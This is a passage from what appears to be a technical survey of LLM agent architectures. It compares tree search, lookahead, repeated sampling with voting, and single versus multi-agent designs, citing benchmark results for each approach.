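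ToolChain* runs the calls only once the plan is complete, so it has nothing to undo but also gets no observations while it searches. On four kinds of tool task, it raised the average success rate from ReAct's 59.3% to 68.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and from 69.6% to 74.7% with GPT-4. ReAct did no better on these tasks than a model that wrote out its whole plan at once (59.2% and 70.0%), so they don't show the loop at its best. ToolChain* also added successful plans to its memory during the test. Removing the memory from either g or h lowered its score with GPT-3.5-Turbo to about 65%.

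*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) runs commands during the search, using Monte Carlo tree search. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes this algorithm as a cycle of four steps: selecting a promising point in the tree, having the model generate commands and running them in a sandbox, evaluating the results, and passing the scores back up the tree. The algorithm selects points with a version of the UCB rule, which gives rarely tried branches a bonus.

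### Looking a few steps ahead

*MAXS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks only a few steps ahead because a full tree search takes a lot of computation. At each step, the model writes four possible continuations, each four steps long. A program uses them to score the candidate steps, then picks one at random, favouring higher scores. Half of the score's weight depends on how much the step raises the probability the model assigns to its own continuation. The other half rewards continuations whose probabilities stay even from step to step. When the candidates' scores are nearly equal, the program stops looking ahead and lets the model write normally.

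Zhang and colleagues tested this with two tools on maths and science questions. They didn't include a plain tool loop; the closest they tested was MAXS with the lookahead removed.

| Method | MiMo-VL-7B: accuracy | MiMo-VL-7B: tokens | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 52.93% | 27 million | 35.21% | 7 million |
| MAXS without lookahead | 58.50% | 244 million | 33.41% | 176 million |
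| MAXS | 63.46% | 986 million | 42.85% | 402 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 48.80% | 99 billion | 32.80% | 41 billion |

Lookahead added 5.0 points for MiMo using about 4 times as many tokens, and 9.4 points for Qwen using about 2.3 times as many. The same number of tokens could have covered several complete attempts and a vote, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. The setting also made search easy because there was little to undo. One tool ran Python, and the other, a "search engine", was really a language model.

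### Going back and keeping score

A search that runs commands needs a way to return to an earlier state. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that the runtime can always restore the agent's context by cutting off the end of the history, but can restore the environment only in part. For example, a mistaken charge has no exact inverse, but a refund may be good enough, while a sent email often has neither an exact inverse nor an adequate remedy.

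Early web agents returned to an earlier state by starting over. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) reset the website and replayed every action up to the chosen point, because the browser's back button lost things like text typed into a form. The replaying added a lot of time. Newer systems can copy the environment directly. *DeltaBox* and *Planarian* (2026) both save and restore whole sandboxes, although *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) still gives a Docker container, an isolated environment for running software, as an example of something a search can't copy once commands have changed its files. In a test on nine system-administration tasks, tree search with ordinary full copies took only 9% longer than with Planarian's faster method, because much of the copying happened while the model was writing.

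Copying still fails when the state is on someone else's computer. A search can generate ten draft emails in a sandbox, but it can't test how the customer would answer each one. If the agent has to change something outside the sandbox, it is safest to search first and run the irreversible command last.

The search also needs to score unfinished work, which is often harder. A program with two bugs may fail its test until the agent has fixed both, so fixing only the first doesn't change the result. Searches therefore often use the model's own judgment or probabilities, but a model can rate a wrong path highly. In the table, for example, Monte Carlo tree search used thousands of times as many tokens as chain of thought and scored lower with both models.

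### Five tries at 30%

Repeated attempts avoid the need to score unfinished work. If each try succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that five tries include a success is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

But the system still has to return one answer, and its success rate depends on how it picks:

| How the system picks from five tries | Chance that its answer is right |
| --- | --- |
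| A check that is always correct | 83% |
| A check that passes every right answer and 10% of wrong ones | 73% |
| At random | 30% |
| Majority vote, if all the wrong tries agree | 16% |

Voting works much better when wrong answers differ from one another. In software repair, tests are often a fairly good check on an answer, but a research question may have no such check. If attempts change the environment, each needs its own copy.

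Real attempts aren't independent either. In *TreeFlex*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model as a ReAct agent for web-style research questions. It answered 41.5% correctly on average. Eight independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a correct answer, but the agent's eight attempts included one for only 56.0% of the questions, because some questions were much harder than others. A majority vote scored just 44.8%. The attempts also overlapped a lot, with all eight together opening an average of 5.3 different documents per question.

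### Letting the model run the search

TreeFlex is a middle case, in which the runtime stores the tree but the model chooses which saved point to continue from. The model sees short summaries of all the saved points, picks a point and writes an instruction. The runtime restores that point, and the model works from there with its usual tools until it saves a new point or proposes an answer. It then returns to the summaries and either approves the answer or picks another point. No algorithm scores the branches. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed score for each point doesn't reflect how the point's value changes as the model finds new evidence in other branches.

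With the same context limit as the ReAct agent, the trained TreeFlex agent answered 48.8% of the research questions correctly. It made about 30 retrieval calls per question, while the ReAct agent made five. Voting over five ReAct runs used 27 calls and scored 44.0%, so the extra searching explains only part of the gain. A much larger context limit raised the ReAct agent's score by just 1.2 points.

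Returning to an earlier point may not be the main reason TreeFlex works. In a separate test on software repair, training lowered the share of runs that did this from 43.0% to 12.2%, while the share of bugs fixed rose from 51.1% to 54.9%. Working from a short, relevant history and reviewing each proposal may matter as much.

### Steps the model can't skip

A fixed workflow guarantees that certain steps happen. The repair system Agentless, for example, always samples many candidate fixes and filters them with tests, so the model cannot submit an untested fix.

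In the earlier example of checking before stopping, one check raised the chance of success from 90% to 98%. An agent that skips that check in 30% of runs succeeds 95.6% of the time, so it fails more than twice as often as one that always checks.

The drawback of a fixed workflow is that its order of steps has to suit every task. If a test fails because a package is missing, a workflow that starts by finding the faulty line will look for a line that doesn't exist, but an agent in a single loop can read the error and install the package.

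*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence about fixing a plan in advance. The paper's orchestrator normally divides up a task as it goes. When it had to divide up the task before starting, its score on varied everyday tasks fell from 71.8% to 68.9%. On research reports, which have a more uniform structure, the score hardly changed (55.2% and 55.0%).

### One agent or several

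Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one design, an orchestrator directed the workers. In the others, the agents debated, worked separately, or had both an orchestrator and direct contact with each other. Average success rates included:

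| Task | One agent | Orchestrator | Another multi-agent design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% (debate) |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% (debate) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 62% | 66.4% (debate) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% (orchestrator plus contact) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% (orchestrator plus contact) |
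| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% (separate) |

The financial tasks were easy to divide because one worker could read company filings while another read the news, and the orchestrator combined their findings. In the crafting game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the item in three turns. The orchestrator assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary. The results in the last two rows of the table are less certain, because each combination of model and design ran on only 20 tasks.

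The "equal" comparison set the same maximum number of iterations for all systems, but orchestrated systems took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for single agents, and had about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. (Kim and colleagues also say they matched reasoning tokens, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) Some of the gain in finance may therefore come from extra computation.

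Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The exact number deserves little weight because they calculated it by dividing two regression coefficients, and the numerator, 0.040, has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155.

### Coordination or just more computation?

When token budgets are equal, a single agent mostly does better than multi-agent systems on questions that need no tools. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave each system the same number of reasoning tokens for questions that combine several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, debate 38.0%, and a chain of workers 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, multi-agent designs did better than the single agent.

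Their explanation uses a result from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single agent can read, and M a message that another agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

where I is mutual information. A message can't contain more information about the answer than the text behind it. However, this compares ideal readers. A real model that loses track of a long history may do better with a short message. The workers may also call tools and bring in new observations, although a single agent with the same tools could have made those calls itself.

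In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) checked how often multi-agent systems keep their advantage when compared with repeated sampling, a fairer baseline than a single attempt. In nine published studies, he found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt by one model and the study also reported a repeated-sampling baseline. The advantage disappeared against that baseline in 53 of them. In one set of debate results, a single attempt averaged 67.0% and five debating agents averaged 71.5%. A vote on those agents' answers before the debate averaged 74.7% and used less computation than the debate.

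### Which tasks split well

For tasks with tools, the most useful explanation is how steps depend on one another. Yuan and colleagues draw a run as a graph that links two steps when one needs the other's result. If only one link joins two parts of the graph, a sub-agent can take one part and needs only the result from that link.

Dividing a task cleanly between agents also reduces how much earlier text is reprocessed. In the earlier example, a 100-turn run processed 10.4 million tokens. Two 50-turn runs, with a 3,000-token message from the first to the second, would process about 5.6 million. This saving can disappear because sub-agents often need background that the main agent already has. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) found that sub-agents kept each history shorter but used substantially more tokens overall. Sub-agents outperformed a single agent with the same written know-how only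 when each subtask had explicit inputs and outputs.

Yuan and colleagues tested single agents against three existing multi-agent methods and their own, SAIGE, which starts a sub-agent only where it predicts a clean split:

| Task | Model | One agent | Best existing method | SAIGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command line | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7% | 71.5% | 75.5% |
| Command line | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1% | 73.1% | 75.1% |
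| Building a code repository | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7% | 47.4% | 49.2% |
| Building a code repository | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Research reports | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Research reports | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| Everyday tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Everyday tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 67.2% | 74.4% |

Single agents did best on most of the coding and command-line tests, where each step tends to depend on many earlier ones, while systems with sub-agents did best on research and everyday tasks. The token budgets weren't matched, but on everyday tasks SAIGE used slightly fewer input tokens than the single agent and only somewhat more output tokens. With DeepSeek, raising the limit from four agents to six lowered SAIGE's score on everyday tasks from 71.8% to 64.0% and nearly doubled its token use.

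### Does outside structure matter less as models improve?

Supporters of the single loop argue that it keeps all the information in one place and gets better whenever the model does, while a developer may have to redesign an elaborate system built around an older model's weaknesses. The gains reported above fit this argument:

| Added structure | Weaker model: gain in points | Stronger model: gain in points |
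| --- | --- | --- |
| ToolChain* instead of ReAct | GPT-3.5-Turbo: 9.2 | GPT-4: 5.1 |
| Lookahead in MAXS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: 9.4 | MiMo-VL-7B: 5.0 |
| TreeFlex instead of ReAct, before training | Qwen3-4B: 7.4 | Qwen3-30B: 5.7 |
| SAIGE on everyday tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 18.2 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 12.1 |

A stronger model has fewer failures left to fix, but in all four rows its gain was also a smaller share of those failures. Four pairs are weak evidence, especially since none includes the strongest current models.

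The case for outside structure is that a program can force a model to consider alternatives and run checks that even a better model may skip. Forcing a model to delegate is riskier. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents had to build a server for running a language model and were scored on the income the server would earn per hour of GPU time. When the rules required at least five sub-agent tasks under the same budget, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from $7.31 to $10.32, but GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its sub-agents small patches to write and no access to the GPU. It spent about 28% of its own tool calls on coordination and completed 8 full-length tests of the server, compared with 21 when it worked alone. It also kept the server design it was given, whereas alone it had earned its income by rebuilding the server's engine.
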